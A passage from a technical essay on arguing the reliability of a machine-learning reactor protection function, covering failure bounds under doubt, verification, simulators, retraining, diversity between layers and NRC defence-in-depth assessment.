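A reliability claim may also be wrong because of a mistake that no test count reveals, such as a hazard that nobody considered. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, include this doubt in the risk. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where thorough safety assessments proved badly wrong. If p<sub>L</sub> is the confidence that the claimed pfd q<sub>L</sub> is true, and q<sub>H</sub> is the worst pfd the system could have if it is false, then the chance of failure on the next demand is at most:

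p<sub>L</sub> × q<sub>L</sub> + (1 − p<sub>L</sub>) × q<sub>H</sub>

In one example, an assessor is 99% confident that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is no worse than one in a billion, and certain that it is no worse than one in a thousand. The worst-case expected pfd is then about one in 100,000. Nearly all of that comes from the 1% doubt, so demonstrating an even smaller pfd with the same confidence would make almost no difference.

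The same applies at the modest levels in the blocked-channel design. If the owner is 95% confident in a pfd of 0.01, and can rule out nothing if the claim is wrong, the bound is:

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.06

An improvement in the claim to 0.001, with the same confidence, reduces this only to 0.051. A fallback claim helps far more. Suppose the owner has separate evidence that the function catches at least nine in ten blockages even if the main argument is wrong:

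0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0145

*Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2025) recommends such fallback arguments, even for modest levels of safety, because they improve the bound during early operation. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) notes that regulators welcome this evidence even though it would be superfluous if the main claim were certain, and Strigini thinks they are right to. For an ML component, the fallback should not rely on the training data or simulator that the main claim depends on. A series of deliberate blockages on a rig would qualify if none of the training data came from that rig.

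The bound also improves with experience. Before any tests, the assessor with 80% confidence in a pfd of 0.001 can only bound the chance of missing the next blockage at about 0.2. After 299 tests without a failure, the same calculation gives 0.0013. The bound falls because the tests rule out the original worst case, a function that misses every blockage. The worst case is now a pfd of about 0.005, which is low enough that the function could plausibly have passed every test but still high enough to raise the bound.

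Airlines collect this kind of experience quickly because a new aircraft type makes thousands of flights. Bishop and colleagues calculate that an operator with 80% confidence in a pfd of 0.00001 needs 1,000 demands without an accident to support a bound of 0.0001. The invented reactor would take 10,000 years to accumulate that many demands. Its owner cannot start cautiously and wait for operation to remove the doubt, so the tests have to remove it before the plant relies on the function.

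### What formal verification proves

Formal verification checks a neural network by proof instead of by sampled tests. Engineers specify a bounded set of inputs and a condition on the output, then use a program to try to prove that the condition holds for every input in the set. For example, they might take one recorded blockage, let every temperature vary by up to 2 °C in either direction, and try to prove that the function still orders a shutdown. Testing alone could not prove this, because the set contains infinitely many combinations of readings.

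Many tools calculate bounds through the network. Suppose the first neuron computes 0.5 × temperature rise − 0.2 × change in flow. If the rise lies between 8 and 10 and the change between 1 and 3, the result lies between 3.4 and 4.8. The tool passes such ranges through every layer. If the final range lies wholly on the "shut down" side, the proof is complete. The ranges usually become too wide because they include combinations of values that cannot occur together. The tool then splits the input set or the cases inside the network and tries again. It ends with a proof, a counterexample or no answer in the time available.

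The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) tests these tools on common problems. One long-standing set uses small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with five inputs and 300 neurons. In 2022 the competition added VGG-16, a photograph classifier with about 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. The problems for this network ranged from changes to a single pixel to small changes to all of them. The number of parameters alone is therefore a poor guide to what the tools can prove. They can handle a very large network if the input set is tiny, but can fail on a much smaller one if the range of inputs is wide.

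A network for the blocked channel could be small enough to verify, and the proof would be useful. It would rule out the abrupt changes between nearly identical inputs that make test results hard to generalise, at least near the recordings that engineers checked. But it would not give a pfd, for several reasons:

- It covers only the chosen neighbourhoods. With 50 sensors, letting each reading vary by 1% of its range in either direction covers about one part in 10<sup>85</sup> of the possible combinations. Real readings occupy a small part of that space, but the proof does not show which part.
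- It assumes that the original label is right and applies to the whole neighbourhood. If the network wrongly outputs "no blockage" for a recording, a tool can prove that it does so robustly.
- It contains no information about how often each neighbourhood occurs, and without that there is no probability.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* combines robustness with an operational profile. Its method divides the input space into small cells and estimates how often real inputs fall in each cell and what share of the cell the model gets wrong. Multiplying these two estimates for each cell and adding the results gives a failure probability, but engineers need a source for the profile and for each cell's label. With 50 sensors there are too many cells to examine individually, so engineers have to sample them or compress the input first,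 which brings back statistical uncertainty.

Verification is much stronger when engineers can specify a property that must hold across the whole operating domain. For example, they might require the function to order a shutdown whenever any channel is more than 40 °C hotter than all its neighbours. A proof would cover every large blockage that produces this pattern, and the proven property could serve as one of the fallback claims. It would not cover the faint early patterns that the owner wanted ML to detect.

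### Evidence from simulation

A simulator is the only practical source of thousands of blocked-channel demands. Engineers can vary the position, size and speed of the blockage, the reactor power and the sensor errors, and draw each run from the estimated operational profile. They also know the true state of every simulated channel, which solves the labelling problem.

The resulting pfd applies to simulated blockages. Suppose the function passes 2,995 runs, which supports a pfd of 0.001, but 2% of real blockages behave in a way that the simulator cannot produce, such as debris that moves from pipe to pipe. In the worst case the function misses all of these:

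0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.021

More runs would barely change this. The owner gains more by reducing the 2%, and that takes evidence about the simulator.

Nuclear engineers already compare their simulators with measurements from rigs and past plant events. A simulator that passes this comparison may be accurate enough for calculating the peak fuel temperature but not for testing an ML function. For example, a simulator that predicts the peak to within 10 °C can still produce unrealistically smooth temperature curves, and a model may have learned to detect blockages from that smoothness. Adelard similarly thinks it will be hard to build confidence in a model trained only on simulated data, because even the most detailed simulations contain simplifications and engineers have little understanding of how small changes in the data affect the resulting model.

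Validating the simulator has to include running the safety function on its output. Engineers could create 30 blockages on a rig, reproduce each one in the simulator, and run the function on both sets of readings. If the function orders a shutdown after 12 seconds on the rig but after 4 seconds in the simulation, the simulator makes blockages too easy to detect, even if the function passes every test. Engineers should also compare recordings of ordinary plant operation with simulations of it. If the function raises matching false alarms on both, that is evidence that the simulated noise is realistic. Thirty comparisons cannot establish that the simulator and the rig agree in every condition, so the owner still has to argue from physics that conditions between those tested on the rig produce no new behaviour.

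If the developers train the function on the same simulator later used to test it, the function can learn the simulator's errors and get better test results because of them. A second simulator, built by a different team, reduces this risk, but some risk remains if both teams took their equations from the same source.

### Ageing sensors and a changing plant

Freezing the model after training keeps its calculations constant, but its inputs still change. Suppose that in the training data, a blocked channel becomes 6 °C hotter than its neighbours in the first minute. After several years, the thermometer in one channel reads 3 °C too low. A blockage there now produces a measured difference of only 3 °C, which the function may treat as normal. The reading is plausible and recent, so a range check does not detect the error.

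Engineers allow for the same drift in the temperature trip by subtracting the largest expected sensor error from its limit. An ML function has no single limit to adjust, so engineers can instead add the largest permitted error to the test recordings, in different combinations of sensors, and require the function to pass on these recordings as well as the originals. The claimed pfd then holds only while every thermometer stays within the tested error, so technicians have to recalibrate the thermometers often enough.

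The owner can also compare each month's readings with the test data and investigate if, for instance, the average temperature difference between channels has changed. This check works for normal operation, where there is plenty of data. It can't detect a change in what a blockage looks like, so the pfd could get much worse without any visible sign before the next blockage. To find out whether the pfd has got worse, engineers have to repeat the blockage tests with the plant's present characteristics.

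Deliberate changes to the plant have similar effects. A new pump may alter the normal pattern of flow, and new fuel may heat up faster. Adelard points out that after an update to another component, the training and test data may no longer apply, and the model then needs an update too. It suggests that an ML system may be feasible only where the owner expects very few changes to the system or its surroundings. Owners of nuclear plants replace much of the instrumentation over decades of operation, so they should estimate the work of keeping the model up to date before choosing ML.

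### Retraining and old evidence

When engineers update conventional software, they analyse which parts the change affects and repeat only the relevant tests. According to Adelard, even the order of the training data can significantly affect an ML model, so any change to the data, algorithm or training process is likely to require complete revalidation. A component that keeps learning in service would need revalidating after every update, because a pfd from earlier tests applies to a previous version.

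The hazard analysis, the simulator validation and the labelled recordings remain valid after retraining because they don't depend on the model's parameters. If engineers stored the inputs from past tests, they can run the new model on them in a few hours. This works for the blocked-channel function because it doesn't alter later readings when it gives no signal. A controller's actions do alter later readings, so engineers need new simulations to test a retrained controller.

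A better average score does not guarantee a better pfd. In the earlier profile, 5% of the blockages in the test set occur during start-up, compared with 20% of those in the plant. Of 1,000 test blockages, 950 occur at full power and 50 during start-up.

| | Missed at full power | Missed during start-up | Missed in total | Estimated pfd in the plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.8% |
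| Retrained model | 1 | 5 | 6 | 2.1% |

The retrained model misses fewer blockages than the old model in the test set, but would miss more than twice as many in the plant. Engineers therefore have to compare the two models under each condition and examine every blockage that only the old one caught.

An owner may still have good reason to think that a change of context has not made the component less reliable. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) extends conservative Bayesian inference to use such a belief. In its example, a self-driving car has driven safely in winter and now has to drive in the same city in summer. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and on this basis the assessor is 90% confident that the car fails no more often in summer. With that level of confidence, 1,000 winter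 scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones. Beyond a certain point, more winter driving adds almost nothing, because the assessor's 10% doubt remains.

The figures are assumed, not measured, and the paper omits the proof of its theorem. More importantly, the car's software stays the same, and the paper leaves software changes to future work. Other studies that Salako and Muhammad cite do use the safety of an old vehicle as evidence for the safety of an improved one, but they assume that the change was an improvement. This assumption is hard to justify for a retrained model. Weather records can support the claim that summer driving is easier, but the main evidence that a new model is no worse than the old one comes from tests of the new model. The owner cannot use those tests to justify the assumption and then count them again as separate evidence that the new model is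 safe.

### Changes agreed in advance

If every retraining needed a full regulatory review, owners might keep using a model that no longer suits the plant. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, has a procedure for avoiding this. Since December 2022, American law has let it approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission, provided that it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. The FDA's final guidance for AI-enabled devices, first issued in December 2024, asks for three parts:

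- A description of the planned modifications, specific enough for the FDA to review, such as retraining an image classifier for a new type of scanner.
- A modification protocol, which sets out how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate it against fixed acceptance criteria and release the update.
- An impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes in combination, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

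If a retrained version does not meet the criteria, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. A change outside the description may need a new submission.

An owner and a nuclear regulator could agree on something similar for the blocked channel. The entries here are invented:

| Change | Condition for using the new version |
|---|---|
| Retraining after thermometer replacement | 299 new simulated blockages without a miss in each power range, and three months with the output disconnected |
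| Retraining after a pump replacement | The same, plus a fresh comparison of the simulator with flow measurements from the new pump |
| Extending the function to a new type of fuel | Outside the plan, so the owner has to submit a new justification |

The plan saves time on approval and prevents anyone from choosing lenient criteria after seeing the results, but it does not reduce the number of tests. Medical manufacturers also have an advantage in checking updates, because hospitals produce thousands of scans they can use, while the reactor's owner depends on the simulator every time.

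Repeated attempts create a further problem. A model with a pfd of exactly 0.01 has a 5% chance of passing 299 tests. If the developers produce ten such models, and each takes its own set of 299 new tests, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup> = 0.40

An owner who released the first version to pass would then have much weaker evidence than the stated 95%. Reusing the same tests weakens the evidence further, because the developers can use each failure to learn which blockages to train on. The plan therefore has to limit the number of attempts or require more tests after each attempt, and it has to keep the test blockages from the developers.

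## Independence and diversity between layers

The tests in the change plan support a pfd for the ML function alone. Whether the blocked-channel design meets its target also depends on how often the function fails on the same blockages as the temperature trip and the operator. If the failures of two layers are independent, the owner can multiply their probabilities, so two moderately reliable layers can together be highly reliable. The fourth premise concerns whether this multiplication is justified.

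Failure probabilities can be multiplied for parts that wear out. If relays in two cabinets each fail at random on one demand in 1,000, both fail on about one in a million. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* accepts this reasoning for hardware but notes that it does not carry over directly to software, which fails because of design mistakes. ML has the same problem, and Adelard's route map suggests treating an AI system's wrong outputs as a new source of systematic faults, which cause the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. Three computers running the same trained model on the same readings therefore all miss the same blockages.

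### Four meanings of "independent"

Engineers use the word in at least four senses:

- Physical separation: the channels are in different places, so one fire cannot destroy both.
- Functional independence: neither channel needs the other in order to work, and neither can stop the other from working.
- Diversity of design: the channels use different sensors, equipment or methods.
- Statistical independence: the probability that both channels fail on a demand is the product of their pfds. If one channel fails, engineers have no reason to change their estimate for the other.

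An inspector can check separation, functional independence and diversity from the plant and its drawings, but these properties do not guarantee statistical independence. Suppose two trips have separate buildings and power supplies. One compares the coolant temperature with a fixed limit, and the other is an ML function that uses only coolant flow readings. During start-up, the reactor produces little heat, so a blocked channel warms up slowly. The pumps are also changing speed, which makes the flow readings noisy. Both trips are therefore more likely to miss a blockage than at full power, even though the blockage is the only thing that connects them.

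### How difficult demands cause joint failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, model this mathematically by considering all the programs that developers might write for one specification. They define θ(x) as the proportion of these programs that fail on demand x, which is also the chance that a randomly developed version fails on x. For ML, the versions are all the models that developers might train for the task.

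Suppose two teams each develop one version without any contact. On a given demand x, both versions fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). To get the overall probability, engineers average this over the operational profile. If E stands for that average:

P(both fail) = E[θ²]

The variance of θ measures how much the difficulty differs between demands. Its definition is Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])², so:

P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

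E[θ] is the average pfd of a single version, so the first term is the result of multiplying the average pfds of two versions. Because the variance cannot be negative, two versions developed in this way fail together, on average, at least as often as this multiplication predicts. The two results are equal only if θ is the same for practically every demand.

In the plant, 20% of blockages occur during start-up. Suppose θ is 0.42 for these and 0.02 for the other 80%:

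One version fails: 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.42 = 0.1

Both fail: 0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.42² = 0.0356

Multiplying the two pfds would give 0.1² = 0.01, but the probability that both versions miss a blockage is 0.0356. The difference of 0.0256 is the variance in pfd between operating conditions. If one version has missed a blockage, there is an 84% chance that the reactor was starting up, so the other version misses the same blockage with probability 0.356, although its overall pfd is only 0.1.

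Very reliable versions can have the same problem. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, versions have an average pfd of 0.0002, and about 99% of inputs cause no version to fail. Majority voting among five versions reduces the failure probability by about two orders of magnitude, whereas independence would give a reduction of more than five orders. Reaching one failure in a billion takes 17 versions, instead of the five needed under independence. Eckhardt and Lee had to assume these figures because there were almost no data on θ.

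Their result is an average over all pairs of versions. A particular pair can do better, and if the two versions fail on entirely different inputs, they never fail together. But the owner would need evidence about that pair to claim this.

θ may be easier to estimate for ML than for conventional software, because training another model is usually cheaper than writing another program. A team could train 100 models on different samples of its data and run them all on the same simulated blockage. If 42 models miss it, θ for that blockage is about 0.42. The estimate covers only models this team would produce with its own data and methods, but the team could use it to identify difficult demands before choosing a second channel.

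### Choosing methods with different weaknesses

In 1989 Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions that developers produce by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ<sub>A</sub> or θ<sub>B</sub>, and one version of each kind fails together with probability:

P(both fail) = E[θ<sub>A</sub>] × E[θ<sub>B</sub>] + Cov(θ<sub>A</sub>, θ<sub>B</sub>)

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to find the same demands difficult, and negative if demands that are difficult for one tend to be easy for the other. In the second case the versions fail together less often than independent ones would. For example, method B might be worse than method A at full power but much better during start-up:

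| | Full power (80% of blockages) | Start-up (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A fails | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.1 |
| Method B fails | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Both fail | 0.0024 | 0.0084 | 0.0036 |

Two versions from method A would fail together ten times as often. An owner should therefore choose a second channel for how well it performs where the first is weak, even if its average pfd is no better. This requires knowing where the first channel is weak, and nobody can list all of those conditions for an ML component.

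Testing and debugging make each version of a program more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off. Suppose engineers test two ML channels on the same recordings and retrain both models whenever either fails. Both channels then improve on the kinds of blockage in those recordings, so their remaining failures will mostly be on kinds that the recordings do not contain, which are the same for both channels.

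### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption on conventional software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). In N-version programming, several teams write programs for the same specification and the system uses the majority output. Engineers were already using or proposing similar designs for aircraft flaps, railway signals and a reactor shutdown system that would detect cooling disturbances.

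Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and every program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests.

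The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If failures had been independent, the individual failure rates would imply about 127 cases with joint failures. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

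Shared teachers do not fully explain the joint failures. One program from California failed 97 times, and one program from Virginia also failed on 94 of those cases. Independent failures would have produced about 0.2 such cases on average. Some of the mistakes came from the problem itself. For instance, several students tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also counts. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs.

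The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to this one application and do not claim that N-version programming is useless. Their result still shows that separate development does not guarantee independent failures, even when the specification is carefully checked and the developers have no contact.

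Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with writing many versions of a program from one specification, because large language models can now write them at low cost. However, if the same model writes all the versions, they in effect have a single author.

### What ML channels share

Two ML channels can share weaknesses for more reasons than two conventional programs can, because their behaviour also depends on data. The table gives examples and remedies for two ML functions that detect blockages.

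| Shared cause | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | All recorded blockages happened at full power, so both models miss blockages during start-up | Separate data sets that cover different conditions |
| Labels | The same person labelled both data sets and overlooked the faintest blockages | Separate labelling, or deliberate blockages on a rig |
| Pretrained model | Both teams adapted a published model that responds poorly to slow changes | Different starting models, or training one channel from scratch |
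| Sensors | Both models read a thermometer that has drifted | Separate sensors that measure different quantities |
| Simulator | Both models learned to recognise unrealistically smooth temperature curves | A second simulator with equations from another source |
| Hard cases | The blockage barely changes any of the readings | A physical signal that responds more strongly |

A pretrained model has already been trained on a large, general data set, and developers then adapt it to their own task.

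Shared sensors and hard cases can also make an ML function fail together with a conventional trip or an operator. The owner can check project records for shared data, labels, models, sensors and simulators. Hard cases are more difficult to find because they come from the demand, not from anything the developers did.

Bloomfield and Rushby cite hard cases as a reason not to expect independence. Their example is an accident in which a pedestrian ended up under a Cruise robotaxi's wheels, and they ask whether any test set would have included such a scene. Hard cases also do not become scarce as developers handle more of them, because the world contains a very large number of different rare situations.

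They also see no feasible way to validate independence. If two systems each have a pfd of 0.0001, multiplying the two gives one joint failure in 100 million demands, and it would take about 300 million failure-free tests to support this figure directly at 95% confidence. More modest claims can feasibly be tested, and tests can show that systems are not independent. The blocked-channel design requires fewer than one joint failure of all three layers per 10,000 demands, which would take about 30,000 tests to support. A simulator could run that many tests of the two automatic trips, but the operator can't take part in 30,000 realistic trials.

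### Five sensors at 90%

In an example from ONR's 2021 study, five independent sensors each have a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.9, meaning that 90% of each sensor's detections are real. Taking a majority vote of the five raises both figures to 0.991.

The recall figure is correct under independence. The majority detects an object if at least three of the five sensors do:

10 × 0.9<sup>3</sup> × 0.1<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.9<sup>4</sup> × 0.1 + 0.9<sup>5</sup> = 0.991

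The precision figure also depends on how common real objects are. It comes to 0.991 if they are present in half of all cases.

Now suppose the sensors still have a recall of 0.9 but find some objects harder to detect than others, with the same θ values as in the start-up example. Each sensor misses 2% of the easy objects and 42% of the hard ones, while the majority misses 0.008% of the easy objects and 35% of the hard ones. If 20% of the objects are hard, the majority's recall is 0.929, so it misses about eight times as many objects as it would if the sensors were independent. When each sensor is more likely to miss an object than to detect it, adding sensors makes the majority more likely to miss it too. For example, if each sensor misses 60% of such objects, a majority of three misses 65%.

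The study says that the claim requires evidence of independent failures, and names incomplete training data and rain as causes that could affect several sensors. It considers rain less serious because the resulting errors are unlikely to be consistent and the system would probably detect them. But if the training data lack a certain kind of object, all the sensors may consistently miss it. The study would therefore require the owner to identify every potential source of such errors and argue why it does not occur, but again nobody can show that such a list is complete.

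### How often different models make the same mistakes

Fumio Machida and colleagues at the University of Tsukuba have applied N-version methods to ML for several years. In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) combine three image classifiers. A majority vote gives no answer if all three disagree, so they weight each model's vote by its confidence and by how dangerous its typical mistakes are. For example, reading a 20 speed limit as 70 is worse than confusing two warning signs. They report that the combination resisted deliberately altered images better than single models did. This improvement does not establish independence, because the combination in the start-up example was also better than either version alone.

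A more direct measure is error consistency, κ, which compares the overlap between two classifiers' errors with the overlap expected by chance. It is zero if they make errors on the same images only as often as chance predicts, and one if their errors coincide completely. For the two versions in the start-up example, κ is 0.28. Studies of image classifiers disagree about which differences in training reduce the overlap:

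- *Beyond accuracy* (2020) compared 16 networks and found that consistency between models was generally very high, even for different architectures (the arrangements of calculations inside the networks). Models from the same family scored somewhat higher on average.
- *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020) compared networks that learned from labelled pictures with networks that first learned from unlabelled ones. The overlap between the groups was as high as the overlap within them.
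- *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) found a clearer difference. It adapted models that generate pictures so that they could classify them. Their errors were more like those of people, whereas ordinary classifiers made errors similar to each other's.

The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), analysed the answers of 349 language models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If they had chosen at random among the wrong answers, they would have agreed 13% and 33% of the time.

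On the first leaderboard, sharing a developer was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement between two models, and sharing a base architecture with about 8. More accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers, even after allowing for these similarities. Improving two channels separately may therefore make them more alike.

This is only indirect evidence for a protection system, because Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. During a blockage, the only wrong answer is not to trip, so two trips that both miss the blockage always agree. The owner needs to know how often both are wrong. The study applies more directly to labelling. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the answers of others, it accepted wrong answers that it shared and so overrated models less accurate than itself. Developers who label test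 recordings with another model may underestimate the failure rate in the same way.

In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) measured joint errors. They drove a simulated car through one town and recorded 2,000 images from each of five cameras. In one arrangement, five different detectors examined the images from the centre camera. In the other, the same detector examined the images from all five cameras.

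The first detector made at least one error on 31% of the frames, and the paper's figures imply that the second made at least one on about 40%. If the errors were independent, both detectors would have failed on 12% of frames, but both failed on 29%. This comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because a few objects that no detector ever finds can cause errors on many frames. Nagao and Machida therefore also counted individual objects. The table gives the average share of objects, including false detections, on which every version was wrong.

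| Number of versions | Same detector, several cameras | Different detectors, one camera |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| 2 | 15.5% | 9.6% |
| 3 | 13.3% | 6.8% |
| 4 | 11.4% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 9.7% | 4.4% |

Using different detectors helped more than using different camera positions, but the benefit of each added detector fell quickly. If five detectors had each been wrong on 19.4% of objects and their errors had been independent, all five would have been wrong on about 0.03% of objects.

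Nagao and Machida also tested all 21 pairs from a pool of seven detectors. Pairs with different architectures did best as a group, while three versions of the YOLO detector shared many errors. But architecture did not reliably predict how individual pairs performed. In the best pair, FCOS and SSD, both detectors were wrong on 7.1% of objects. In the worst, SSD and YOLOv5n, which also have different architectures, both were wrong on 15.8%. An owner therefore has to measure joint errors for the chosen pair rather than infer them from a description of the models.

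A correct answer from one version helps only if the system uses it. Nagao and Machida found that adding cameras lowered the overall detection score under every voting rule they tried. A shutdown system that any channel can trigger needs only one correct shutdown order, but each extra channel adds false alarms.

None of these experiments used readings from an industrial plant. Physical laws closely link a plant's temperatures and flows, which could make errors easier to avoid but also more similar between models.

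### Which kinds of diversity have evidence behind them

Two reports for the American nuclear regulator list kinds of diversity. NUREG/CR-6303, from 1994, has six: design, equipment, function, people, signals and software. NUREG/CR-7007, from 2010, has seven. It splits equipment into manufacturer and logic-processing hardware, and replaces people and software with "life-cycle" and "logic". Neither report lists training data, because both were written for systems whose logic is designed by people. An ML system would need the additional entries in the last three rows of the table.

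| Kind of diversity | Example for the blocked channel | Evidence that it reduces joint failures |
|---|---|---|
| Design | An ML function beside a fixed temperature limit | Strong argument, since a fixed limit has no training faults, but no measured rate of joint failure |
| Signal | One channel reads temperature, the other flow or sound | Extra camera positions helped modestly in Nagao and Machida's simulation, but these all gave the same kind of signal |
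| Function | One channel inserts control rods, the other injects a liquid that absorbs neutrons | Physical analysis shows that it helps if the rods jam, but it does not help to detect a blockage |
| Equipment | Computers from different manufacturers | Helps against hardware faults, but not if both computers run the same model |
| People or life-cycle | Separate development teams | Weak: Knight and Leveson found shared faults across two universities |
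| Software or logic | Different model architectures | Mixed: fewer joint errors for most such pairs in the driving simulation, but high consistency across families in *Beyond accuracy* |
| Training data and labels | Separate recordings and labellers | Plausible, but none of these experiments isolates the effect |
| Training objective | One model classifies, the other learns to generate normal readings | Mixed: different errors for generative classifiers, but no benefit from self-supervised training |
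| Pretrained model and simulator | A different starting model and simulator for each channel | Indirect: Kim and colleagues found more agreement between models with the same base architecture, while the effect of a shared simulator is unmeasured |

Counting the rows in which two channels differ would be a poor measure of their independence, because two models with different architectures, built by different teams and manufacturers, can still learn from the same full-power recordings. For the blocked channel, I would put a different physical signal first, because it is the only listed difference that can make a hard case easy to detect. I would put separate recordings second, because missing start-up data is a known weakness of the ML function.

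The owner can also measure the dependence between the two trips instead of assuming a value for it. The temperature trip has a pfd of 0.001, so 3,000 simulated blockages would contain only about three that it misses, too few to test the ML function on. But engineers can calculate the temperature trip's response quickly because it follows a simple rule. They could simulate 300,000 blockages, select the 300 or so that the temperature trip misses, and run the ML function on those. If the function misses 60 of them, its failure probability on these blockages is about 20%, whatever its average pfd. This estimate does not require the trips to be independent, but the simulator must reproduce the blockages that the temperature trip would miss in the real plant.

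## Calculating what the layers achieve together

Even if the owner has measured how often the ML function fails on the blockages that the temperature trip misses, the owner still has to show the fifth premise, that all the layers together keep unprotected demands below one in 100,000 years. A probabilistic analysis calculates how often all the layers fail on the same demand, whereas a deterministic analysis assumes that one layer has failed and checks whether the rest of the plant copes.

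Regulators use both deterministic and probabilistic analysis. *Regulatory decision making on Nuclear Systems containing artificial intelligence* (White, 2023) describes ONR's approach to conventional computer-based safety systems as primarily deterministic. A deterministic approach is attractive for ML because analysts can assume that a component has failed without knowing its probability of failure on demand (pfd).

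### Assuming that the digital system has failed

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has the most developed deterministic method, the defence-in-depth and diversity assessment. The basic procedure comes from NUREG/CR-6303, the 1994 report that also listed six kinds of diversity. NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) contains the criteria its reviewers now apply. It concerns design defects hidden in digital equipment until a plant condition triggers them in several redundant parts at once. Traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely this is, so the assessment evaluates the consequences instead.

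Analysts divide the digital system into blocks, which are sets of equipment and software whose internal failures should not spread beyond the block. If several functions use the same software block, analysts assume that it fails in all of them together. They then combine each event in the plant's accident analysis with the assumed failure and calculate what happens. They may use realistic starting conditions instead of the pessimistic ones that designers normally use. For events that the owner expects during the plant's life, the coolant boundary must stay intact and any release must stay within 10% of the dose guideline values. For rarer accidents, the release may reach the full guideline values, but the coolant boundary and the containment must both stay intact.

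An owner can avoid part of this analysis by showing that the common cause failure will not occur. One way is testing, but NRC accepts this only if the tests cover every possible combination of inputs, every possible sequence of inputs and every path through the logic. A very small decision tree with a few on/off inputs might meet this requirement, but the blocked-channel function could not, because it has 50 sensors. Another way is to build enough diversity into the digital system itself that its parts do not share the defect.

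Otherwise, the owner can show that an existing system, a new system or an operator protects the plant, by performing either the same function or a different one. This alternative need not meet the standards for safety equipment, but it must work reliably in the conditions of the event and be unlikely to suffer the same failure. For example, manual controls should connect downstream of the digital equipment so that a failure of that equipment cannot block the operator's command.

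### Silence and harmful action

The method covers two kinds of failure. The digital system may do nothing when the plant needs it, or it may act when nothing is wrong. For the ML function, the assessment might begin like this:

| Plant event | Assumed ML failure | What has to cope |
|---|---|---|
| Blockage at full power | No shutdown order | The temperature trip, before the fuel is damaged |
| Blockage during start-up | No shutdown order, and "no blockage" on the display | The temperature trip, or an operator who reads separate thermometers |
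| Normal operation | Unneeded shutdown order | Cooling after shutdown |
| Loss of a coolant pump | Intermittent shutdown orders while other systems respond | Shutdown logic that completes a shutdown once it has started |

NRC treats a needless action as the start of an event and does not combine it with another accident, so the last row goes further than NRC's method requires. The row is worth including for ML because a failed pump produces unusual readings, and a trained model is most likely to give a wrong output when readings are unusual.

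A half-completed action can be worse than none. In NRC's example, one division of an emergency cooling system starts while the display falsely indicates that the whole system has started. Operators may take longer to discover and correct this than a complete failure. An ML function could fail in the same way if it controlled several cooling valves, opened only some of them and reported success. NRC adds that needless actions are usually noticeable because they start equipment. A failure to act gives no such sign, and White warns that it may be difficult to identify when an AI system has failed.

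The blocked-channel design can pass this assessment. If the ML function gives no signal, the temperature trip shuts the reactor down. The trip compares a reading with a fixed limit, so it cannot share a training fault with the ML function. The owner would have to show that the trip acts early enough and that it does not depend on the same thermometers as the ML function.

However, a pass shows less than the fifth premise requires. Reviewers may assume that diverse blocks work as designed, so the analysis leaves out the one demand in 1,000 on which the temperature trip fails. The assessment also gives the ML function no credit, which is one end of the range that Bloomfield and Rushby describe. At the other end, the safety case relies fully on ML components. The owner learns that a mistake in the model cannot disable the protection by itself, but not how often the protection fails.

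### Asking whether the failure matters enough

Until recently, American policy left little room for arguments about probability. The NRC's staff proposed a change in SECY-22-0076 in August 2022, and the commissioners approved it with edits in May 2023. An owner no longer has to install a diverse automatic system if a risk calculation shows that a common cause failure is not significant.

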